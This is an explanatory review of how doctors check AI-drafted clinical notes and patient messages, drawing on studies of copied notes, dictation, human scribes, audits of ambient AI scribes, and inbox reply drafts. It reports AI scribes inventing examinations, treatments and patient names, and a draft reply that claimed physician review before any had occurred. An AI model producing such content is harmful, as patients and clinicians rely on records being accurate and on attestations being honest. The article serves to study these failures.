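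Simulation is a compromise between vignettes and clinics, giving doctors a simulated patient to examine and a colleague waiting for an answer without putting anyone at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined mannequins representing six intensive care patients with sepsis, while an experimenter played the bedside nurse. The doctors received safe and unsafe AI recommendations and had to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour.

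Planted errors are also much more frequent than most real ones should be, which exaggerates the total harm. They appeared in half of the cases for one Lahore group and in 30% of the later mammograms, a rate that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites as a reason not to apply the results directly to practice. In Jabbour and colleagues' figures, a good prediction adds 2.9 points to accuracy and a biased one takes away 11.3, so the tool improves average accuracy as long as fewer than about one prediction in five is biased. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, so a tool that improves average accuracy could still do net harm if the errors it caused were more dangerous than those it prevented.

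For any single error, though, a high error rate probably makes the harm look too small. Doctors who see three serious mistakes in six cases have good reason to become suspicious, unlike doctors who see one in 200. The drug experiments suggest that this suspicion can develop slowly, since physicians kept trusting labels that were useless throughout. Researchers can limit the problem by starting with correct advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

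Planted errors may be unlike those a real system makes, and researchers can make them easier or harder to spot. The study of the commercial mammography tool avoids this problem because it used the tool's own errors. However, the researchers chose the cases so that the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60, far more often than it would be in a screening clinic.

Participants may also expect a trick. Physicians who join a study of AI just after 20 hours of training in evaluating its output critically are likely to check more than they would in the clinic, which would make the Lahore result an underestimate. Conversely, a study can overestimate the effect if participants assume that researchers would not show them meaningless information. This is most plausible for the drug experiments, where only the label distinguished one patient from another.

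## Copied notes, dictation and human scribes before AI

The planted-error trials mostly tested how doctors handle advice. An AI-drafted note differs from advice because the doctor signs it as their own writing. Long before language models, doctors were signing text they had not written, and studies of copied notes, dictation and scribes give some idea of how many mistakes they caught.

### Where the words in a note come from

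Hospital doctors write a daily progress note on each patient, recording how the patient is, what the examination found and what the team plans to do. With copy-forward, the doctor starts from a copy of an earlier note and updates it. Auto-fill pulls in vital signs, test results or drug lists from elsewhere in the record. Templates supply an outline, sometimes with default findings such as "lungs clear", which stay in the note unless the doctor deletes them, even if nobody examined the patient's lungs.

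*Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) was an early attempt to measure these shortcuts. It covered 23,630 hospital notes by 460 clinicians, who had typed just 18% of the text in a typical note, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2017). *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured them in notes from clinic visits in Oregon. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examined an intensive care unit, where residents (doctors in specialist training) write most of the notes and attending physicians supervise them.

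| Notes | Typed or dictated | Copied | Template or auto-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital progress notes (2017 study) | 18% | 46% | 36% |
| Clinic notes, 2018 (Rule and colleagues) | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Intensive care residents, 2017 to 2022 (Grattan and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care attending physicians, 2017 to 2022 (Grattan and colleagues) | 26% | 17% | 57% |

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, wrote between 2015 and 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and nearly half of that came from another author's note. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2%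 in 2020. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match.

Copying is often sensible, since retyping a patient's surgical history helps nobody. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that clinicians copy to keep important facts in view, because the software requires a new document each time. But copying also makes records long. A doctor with ten patients whose records were of median length would have more than 80 single-spaced pages to read.

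Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer check the copied text in 173 residents' notes against orders, drug records and scan reports. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The study did not check typed text for comparison, and freshly typed notes might have omitted just as much. Only outdated statements, 11% of the errors, became more common as the copied share of a note rose. More worryingly, the physical examination in 18 notes consisted entirely of text from another author.

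### A plan that nobody carried out

*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) describes a 77-year-old woman with a previous blood clot in her lung who was admitted to a teaching hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration after chemotherapy. The admitting intern wrote that she would get heparin injections to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered them. The next day, an intern on a different team copied the plan into a new note. That note was carried forward on four consecutive days, and a resident and an attending physician cosigned it. Two days after going home, the woman returned, short of breath, with a clot in her lung. Staff discovered only then, from the medication record, that she had never received heparin.

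Heparin might not have prevented the clot, and a doctor can forget an order with paper records too. But each copied note made it look as if the patient was getting the drug. The cosigners could not have found the mistake by reading the note alone, because the plan was sound. They would have had to compare it with the medication record.

Copying can also spread a statement that was never true. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a man with chest pain whose record listed a history of "PE". An emergency doctor took this to mean pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and ordered a scan, but the patient said he had never had a clot. The doctor traced the letters back nearly ten years to a note where they stood for "physical examination". Hirschtick suspects that doctors who sign electronically feel they are vouching only for accurate copying, and leave responsibility for the content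 with the original writer.

### Dictation, checked twice

Dictated notes allow a better test, because a recording shows what the doctor said. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated at two US health systems in 2016 (*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, 2018). Speech-recognition software produced the first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own transcripts from the recordings and counted the errors left at each stage. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader understood the note and so affect the patient's future care.

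| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's signature | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors they received, and the doctors removed 29% of those that remained. For clinically significant errors, the transcriptionists removed 91% (427 of 468) and the doctors removed 49% of the rest (20 of 41), so the transcriptionists accounted for about 96% of those removed. All these figures are net, since people also introduce errors when they edit.

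The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who saw only the errors that a professional had missed. They also seem to have paid more attention to the serious errors, because they removed only 27% of the rest. But some doctors can hardly have read the notes they signed. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. The question marks were still there in 16 of the signed notes, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. Delay may have contributed, since half of the notes waited about a day or longer for a signature, and one waited 146 days.

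Some errors were easy to see because they were out of place, as when the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". Others read smoothly, as in one note where a prescription for the painkiller oxycodone lost the instruction to take it only as needed, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

*For the record*, the 2026 review of ambient scribes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference to drafts. It does, but the total fell by 121 notes, and the transcriptionists' work accounts for 106 of them. If the doctors had reviewed the raw text without the transcriptionists and caught 49% of its clinically significant errors, about 240 errors would have remained instead of 21. They would probably have caught more than 49%, because raw text contains more obvious nonsense, but they would also have had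 far more to fix.

Hospitals were already moving to systems in which doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors using such a system took 18% longer than with a keyboard and left 4.3 times as many errors.

### Human scribes

A medical scribe sits in on the consultation and writes the note while the doctor and patient talk. Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, report that the United States had about 10,000 scribes in 2014 and that forecasters expected 20,000 by 2016. Many had little or no experience of health care. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Scribe FAQ* states that the role has no training or background requirements.

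The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, neither supports nor prohibits scribes. Its *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* advises hospitals to train scribes and to set out how physicians must review what they write, and lists a physician's failure to verify entries as a safety risk. According to California Healthline's *Joint Commission Releases Guide for Scribe Data Entry*, earlier guidance had the scribe sign and date each entry before the practitioner did.

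Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, requires less. Under a 2017 rule that ACEP quotes, a doctor who signs a scribe's note affirms that it "adequately documents the care provided", and the scribe need not sign. The companies that process Medicare's claims interpreted this in different ways. One told doctors that "there is no need for an attestation", while another required the scribe to act as a "living recorder" and both people to document this. In *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells doctors who rely on a medical student's note to "review and verify (sign and date)" it, and a claims reviewer sees only the signature and date. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* (2025) reports that CMS has since applied the signature requirement to text that AI transcribes.

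Pranaat and colleagues tested what scribes produce before a doctor reviews it. Five experienced scribes watched three filmed gynaecology visits and wrote notes in a copy of the hospital's record system. The researchers compared these with an expert's notes, using one measure for facts left out and another for facts added. Individual scribes scored between 38% and 81% on these measures. All five scribes recorded the same fact only 17% of the time, and two of them documented examination findings that were not in the film. The scores may understate accuracy, because the scribes could not ask questions and true details counted as errors if the expert had left them out.

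Scribed notes from real clinics look better. *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality* compared 75 scribed notes with 75 that doctors at the same practice had written before it had a scribe. Average quality was the same, at 15.6 out of 22, but reviewers rated the account of the patient's illness as clear in 92.0% of scribed notes and 69.3% of the others. The doctors liked to write the assessment and plan themselves, so they had asked the scribe to spend less time on them. Neither study compared a scribe's draft with the version the doctor signed, so it is unknown how often doctors catch scribes' errors.

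### The sentence that unlocks payment

Medicare already pays teaching hospitals for training residents and for the time senior doctors spend supervising them. It pays the senior doctor a separate fee for a resident's visit only if the senior doctor took part. According to *Medicare* (1998), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, records did not adequately show that the senior doctor was present for 67% of the claims GAO reviewed in 1971 and 49% of those it reviewed in 1986.

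The government then began to demand money back. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found many bills from University of Pennsylvania doctors where nothing in the record showed that the doctor was there. In December 1995 the university agreed to pay about $30 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a national series of audits followed. By April 1998, four institutions had settled for a total of $67.6 million. The audits of Yale and Dartmouth found no significant errors. Dartmouth's audit took ten months, cost the institution about $1.7 million by its own estimate, and found $778 in errors.

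These audits tested what doctors had written, so a senior doctor who examined the patient but recorded nothing would have failed, and one who never entered the room could have passed by writing the right sentence. GAO also found that the inspector general had overstated the problem by implying, without support from the audit papers, that doctors had billed for days when they were not working.

Medicare later told teaching physicians which kinds of notes were inadequate. AAPC's *CMS Educates Teaching Physicians on Documentation Requirements* lists "Agree with above" and a countersignature alone as examples, because neither shows whether the doctor saw the patient. Practices responded by recommending more explicit wording. UBMD's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2025), from a group of doctors' practices in Buffalo, New York, recommends a sentence that begins "I saw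 and evaluated the patient". For office visits, it supplies the sentence as a macro, a command that inserts ready-made text. The guide warns that the practice cannot bill without this documentation. It also tells doctors to add something specific to each patient, and says a record is insufficient if both the resident and the senior doctor use only macros.

The requirement for specific detail is the most useful part. UBMD quotes a Medicare contractor that accepts the stock sentence as the minimum but prefers something like "Agree with his finding of aortic murmur and plan for echocardiogram later today." A doctor could still copy that detail from the resident's note, but would have to find it first.

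### How good a precedent this is

Of the evidence from before AI, the findings on signing apply best to AI drafts. A doctor who signs an AI draft is in much the same position as one who signed a copied note, as both have readable text and little time. The signature covers every sentence equally, whether the doctor typed it or never looked at it. Hospitals could address this, since Epic's record system already tracks which characters the author typed, copied or took from a template. Hirschtick suggested highlighting copied text so that readers would treat it with more suspicion, and the same could work for AI text.

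Payment also gives doctors a reason to accept a longer draft, because deleting a paragraph may remove support for the bill. Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than notes for visits billed at level 3, after adjusting for other factors. This doesn't show that doctors pad their notes, since sicker patients need longer ones.

AI drafts differ from these older kinds of notes in where the text comes from. A doctor can ask a scribe, who heard the conversation, whether the patient had stopped taking a tablet or only run out of it. Doctors who dictated had composed the note themselves, which should have made a wrong word easier to notice. Copied text, apart from a template's defaults, was originally written by a person, and the emergency doctor could trace "PE" back to its origin. An AI hallucination has no earlier note to check, so the doctor has to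 rely on memory, or on the recording if the software keeps one.

In other ways AI drafts may be safer. An ambient scribe works from today's conversation, so it should repeat fewer outdated statements than copy-forward does, and speech recognition has improved since 2016. But in the dictation study, people whose only job was to check the text made most of the corrections, and a clinic that replaces dictation with an AI scribe usually has nobody in that role. Until better figures exist, such a clinic would be safer assuming that its doctors catch about half of serious errors rather than nine-tenths, though the estimate of half is based on only 41 errors.

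## Ambient scribes and the notes clinicians sign

An ambient scribe can draft the note for a 15-minute consultation in about a minute, according to *For the record*. The doctor is usually the only person who reads it before it enters the patient's record.

### From the microphone to the signature

The software can use only what the microphone picks up. If a patient points to her knee and says "it hurts here", the recording doesn't show where she is pointing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Some of the clinicians now say what they see aloud so that the recording includes it, such as "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm".

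Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the software transcribed pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as *plantenzorg*, the Dutch word for plant care. The software also turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported having no fun. A doctor who reads the draft at all will catch those errors, but a swap between two real drugs is harder to see. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a note in which Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine.

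The software also has to work out who said what. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it.

Next, a language model condenses the transcript into a note under headings such as history, examination and plan. It has to choose what matters and turn everyday speech into medical language, so the note can be wrong even when the transcript is right. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* graded the transcripts and notes of six products separately. Two products had good transcripts and excellent notes, while another had an excellent transcript and a good note. All six products left out information.

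In one consultation that Fox and colleagues ran through commercial scribes, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One product wrote "Thumb spica applied" in its note, and a second made the same mistake. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash, so the next doctor to read it would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

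Finally, the clinician moves the draft into the record, edits it and signs. *For the record* cites one comparison in which most products still needed copying and pasting at this stage, which adds a chance to put text in the wrong place.

### Four audits of AI drafts

Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a resident read the doctor's while a commercial AI scribe drafted the note. The two products tested produced 44 drafts, which the residents then checked for mistakes. They found 127 errors in 31 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The residents had just read the script aloud, so they knew what the note should contain better than a doctor does at the end of a clinic. However, a tidied script read aloud is easier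 to transcribe than a real visit.

In a study at the US Veterans Health Administration, Ashok Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored them for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. For a patient with back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

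The clinicians in that study wrote from a recording with no patients waiting, so their notes were probably better than the ones they write on a working day. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI drafts with the notes that clinicians had written for the same 18 appointments. The AI drafts scored slightly higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The clinicians' notes were a little more accurate, while the drafts were more thorough and better organised. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle which notes are better.

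The scoring scale is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note in the veterans' study, which should have averaged out some of the noise.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on the pilot at the University of California, Davis, that produced the invented diabetes diagnosis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes from real visits. They assessed 356 of the drafts themselves and rated each error from 0 (negligible) to 5 (a risk of serious and imminent harm).

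| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where the physician rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information that was misattributed or did not belong | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Hallucinations were rarer than omissions but about twice as likely to get a serious rating. Taylor concludes that 94.7% of the 356 notes were free of significant errors, meaning 19 had an error rated 4 or 5. Sixty-eight percent of the notes had no error rated 1 or above.

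Nobody compared these drafts with a recording, so the survey includes only the errors that the physicians noticed. If they noticed about half of the serious ones, as doctors did when checking dictated notes, roughly another 5% of the drafts contained an unnoticed serious error. The physicians were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to rate.

Fox and colleagues conducted the largest of the four audits by number of notes. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which wrote 565 notes. Most of the consultations were simulated visits from public research collections, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, checked every note for errors 12 times and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these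 by checking the note against the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Two clinicians checked samples of the surviving findings and upheld 32 of 33. They also judged 13 of 13 rejected findings to be real errors. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

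The design makes some errors more likely than they would be in a clinic, because none of the scribes had access to a patient record and they sometimes made up a name or sex. One scribe gave the name "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, to a patient whose name was inaudible. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### Why the error rates disagree

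Fox and colleagues then tested how much their own rate depended on the reviewer. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared the results under four standards. The strict standard was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one was to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable.

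| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, plus a third model for ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict review found an error in 28% of the notes, and the lenient review found one in 97% of the same notes. The lenient review kept all 134 errors that the full strict panel had upheld and added 889 more, so the two differ only in what they count as an error. Neither percentage is the true error rate. A hospital that wants to know how often a draft is dangerous needs something like the strict standard, while a doctor deciding what to fix before signing is closer to the lenient one. The Davis physicians edited about 85% of their drafts.

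Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output. It benefits if buyers believe that scribes make many mistakes and that a vendor's error rate means little without a careful evaluation. The researchers used none of its products to measure the errors, and they released their prompts and findings. The comparison of standards is easier to trust than the 31.3% because anyone can rerun it and the researchers changed only the instruction between the first and last rows of the table. Nobody outside the company can check the rates for each scribe, since the researchers withheld the products' names and the text of the notes.

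Much of the disagreement among the audits comes from their different standards of review. Biro's residents counted any error and found errors in 70% of drafts, which lies between the strict and lenient results. Taylor's 94.7% is based only on problems that physicians thought could cause serious harm. Counting every problem rated 1 or above gives a rate of 32% for the Davis notes, almost the same as Fox and colleagues' 31.3%.

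That match is partly luck, because AI graders in the Fox audit classed 476 of the 617 errors as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care. By that measure, the commercial scribes did far worse than the one at Davis, where about 5% of notes had a serious error.

Reviewers who check each sentence against a transcript probably find errors that a physician working from memory misses. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes without its help. This gap is similar to the one between the Fox and Davis results. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed the errors in about three-quarters of the notes that had them. But it may have flagged things that don't matter. When ten clinicians in a related study judged whether flagged errors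 were genuine, their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Audits also differ in whether they count errors per note or per sentence. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports work by the scribe company Tortus in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If errors fall at random, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, which is close to one note in three. Errors probably cluster in a few notes, which would make the share of notes with a hallucination lower.

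None of this shows that doctors would write better notes unaided. Another vendor's study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. Vendors have an interest in such comparisons, but physicians' notes probably do contain errors, since earlier research found them in copied and dictated notes.

### What clinicians change before they sign

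All four audits examined drafts, so they can't show what share of errors clinicians catch. Taylor Anderson, a doctor who led another audit of scribes in 2025, complained that there was no research on the edited note that goes into the chart, according to The Hospitalist. Researchers do have records of how much clinicians edit the drafts.

At Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Editing varied widely among physicians, with one changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

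These percentages don't measure how many errors physicians fixed, since correcting "left" to "right" changes only one word. The ear, nose and throat surgeons gave all 26 drafts they assessed a perfect score, but the median edit to their notes was 34.4%, compared with 8.3% in family practice. They were evidently rewriting drafts they considered free of errors. Taylor suggests that hospitals monitor the percentage for signs that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A sudden fall in one physician's edits might be worth asking about, but a low figure could also mean that the software had improved.

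*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analysed 62,811 sections of notes drafted by two vendors' scribes. Clinicians mostly deleted sentences (216,199) or added their own (165,939), and reworded only 52,542.

Many of the changes clinicians make to AI drafts concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 visits and found that the most common edits were to orders such as tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Language style accounted for only 7.2%. These edits are good evidence that clinicians read at least some of the draft closely, but they can't show which wrong orders and prescriptions clinicians left in.

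Guo and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who gave several reasons for editing drafts. One was that drafts turn a possibility into a fact. If a doctor says a back problem is likely to be a slipped disc, the draft may record the diagnosis without the "likely". Others edited to protect themselves, for example by writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of stating that the patient doesn't have it. Some added detail to support the bill. An insurer may require a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before it pays for spinal surgery, and the conversation with the patient may not have covered this clearly.

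### Why omissions are harder to notice

Biro explains the difference between omissions and inventions in terms of memory. A doctor who reads a false aspirin allergy in a draft only has to recognise the error, while a doctor whose draft leaves out an allergy has to recall the conversation unprompted. Recall gets harder once the doctor has seen several more patients. The Davis physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments came after more than 21 hours.

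The nursing researcher Maxim Topaz told the reporter Anderson spoke to that the gap is harder to see because the rest of the note still reads coherently. Some omissions also look normal. Clinicians often record that a patient does not have a symptom, which helps to rule out a diagnosis, but Guo and colleagues' interviewees said that drafts tend to drop these negative answers. A note that doesn't mention chest pain could mean that the patient denied it or that nobody asked.

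Omissions are hard for auditors to assess too. Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions, because reviewers can check a statement against the transcript but have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. As a result, omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their audit and between 54% and 86% in others.

Software can't yet check notes for omissions in the doctor's place. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested whether AI models could tell sound notes from notes with a known fault. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the note contained something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. The best method, which lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note, caught 36.9% of the notes with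 an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check the places where their audit found the most serious errors:

- allergies, medicines and doses
- examination findings, especially after a remote consultation
- the patient's name and sex, if the record didn't supply them
- the diagnosis the clinician gave the patient
- tests and treatments that the note records as done when the clinician only planned them

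A list like this helps with omissions because it tells the doctor what to look for. A doctor could also write down the main decisions before opening the draft, then check that each one is there. This takes time, but much less than writing the note, and it might preserve some of the thinking that goes into writing one. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports a review's warning that scribes may deprive clinicians of opportunities to develop clinical reasoning.

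Some authorities would rather make doctors confirm that they have checked the notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors. Each vendor submitted notes from the same two simulated recordings, and evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine made up information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points, with no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still been approved. The evaluators did not watch the vendors produce the notes, so vendors could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

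Ontario did not require doctors to attest in the software that they had verified a note, and the auditor recommended that it should. The purchasing agency agreed to study whether this was feasible. A compulsory tick box would make it harder for a doctor to claim that nobody had told them to check, but like a stock attestation, it would not show that they had read the note.

### Time, burnout and attention to patients

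Clinicians have good reasons to want scribes. The cardiologists in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* report that eye contact and listening improved immediately because the keyboard was no longer in the way. In their first evaluation, documentation time fell by about 30% per outpatient visit.

*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* summarises the stronger evidence, including a randomised trial of two scribes, DAX and Nabla. Clinicians' scores on the Mini-Z, a short questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, improved by 2.83 points with DAX (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.37) and 2.69 with Nabla (1.14 to 4.23). DAX also made clinicians' work feel less demanding. Everyone knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have raised the scores. Fox and colleagues point out that the trial surveyed physicians about errors but did not audit the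 notes.

The time savings look smaller in the largest comparison. *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patients, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7). They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Clinicians who choose to adopt a scribe may differ from those who don't, for instance because they had more paperwork to begin with.

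A doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours would save about 50 seconds per patient at that rate. This figure already allows for whatever checking the adopters did. If they spent one more minute on each note, the saving would disappear. Careful editing can take much longer, and *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. Some clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said that proofreading had sometimes offset the time they saved.

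A hospital that buys ambient scribes to fit in more appointments therefore has a reason not to ask how long its doctors spend checking notes. A hospital that buys them to reduce burnout has less of a conflict. The benefit may come from not having to type during visits or write notes from scratch in the evening, and doctors could keep much of it even if they spent the time saved on review.

Doctors who already have human scribes stand to gain less from AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* compares the two across 710 emergency department visits. Their notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's notes were worse for children. Physicians using the AI also added more text themselves and spent longer in the notes.

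### Patients who find the errors

Apart from the clinician, the patient is often the only person who heard the conversation. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch, the official patient watchdog in England, collected 44 accounts from members of the public there. Several came from patients who had noticed an error that a clinician had missed. One, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, which the service eventually corrected and told them was a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read the notes on the NHS app and did not recognise what they had meant to say.

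Stanciuc describes further cases that Healthwatch had gathered by August 2026. A test result of "null demyelination" lost its first word, so a patient was wrongly told that they had nerve damage of the kind seen in multiple sclerosis. One summary recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.

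Patients can catch some of these errors more easily than others. Someone who has never taken Prozac will see that the note is wrong. Few people could tell that a word was missing from "demyelination", and a patient who didn't take in the instruction about migraine medicine won't notice that the letter omits it. People volunteered these stories, so they don't show how common such errors are. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than usual.

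Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 38% supported scribes and 37% opposed them. In the same poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's output. Nearly 90% of those who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware that a scribe had been used. Some of their clinicians will not have used one, but patients who don't know that software wrote their note have less reason to look for its mistakes.

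Knowing about the scribe can also change what a patient is willing to say. 48% would be comfortable with one during a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse. If a patient leaves something out because of the microphone, no reviewer can add it to the note.

Healthwatch wants services to tell patients at booking about scribes and whom to contact about an error in the record. An error that a patient finds in a signed note has already got past the clinician, so a hospital that kept the recordings and logged patients' error reports would start to learn what its doctors miss. The count would be too low, because many patients never read their notes.

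## AI-drafted messages and discharge papers

Discharge papers and replies to patients' messages tell people what to do next, so an error the clinician misses can change what a patient does that evening. A patient who finds a mistake in a clinic note, by contrast, is usually reading about a past visit.

### From the inbox to the patient

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a secure website or app linked to the electronic record. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's clinics used AI to draft replies in 2023. One language model sorted each message by topic, such as test results or paperwork. Another, GPT-4, then wrote a reply from the message, the last clinic note and a few details such as the patient's age and allergies, so facts found only elsewhere in the record could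 not affect the draft.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at the University of California, San Diego, in which a draft reply to a patient's message took about a minute to appear. The doctor saw the draft with the message and could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The first option opened the draft for editing and added a closing with the doctor's name. The doctor signs off by pressing send, because the reply then goes to the patient as the doctor's own advice, usually without a colleague reading it first.

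By default, the San Diego software also added a statement that a computer had generated part of the message and that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. One of the two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print in full ended with this statement before any doctor had reviewed or edited the draft. A doctor who sent such a draft unchanged would have sent a false attestation. Patients can at least learn from the statement that software was involved, a disclosure California law does not require if a licensed clinician has reviewed the message.

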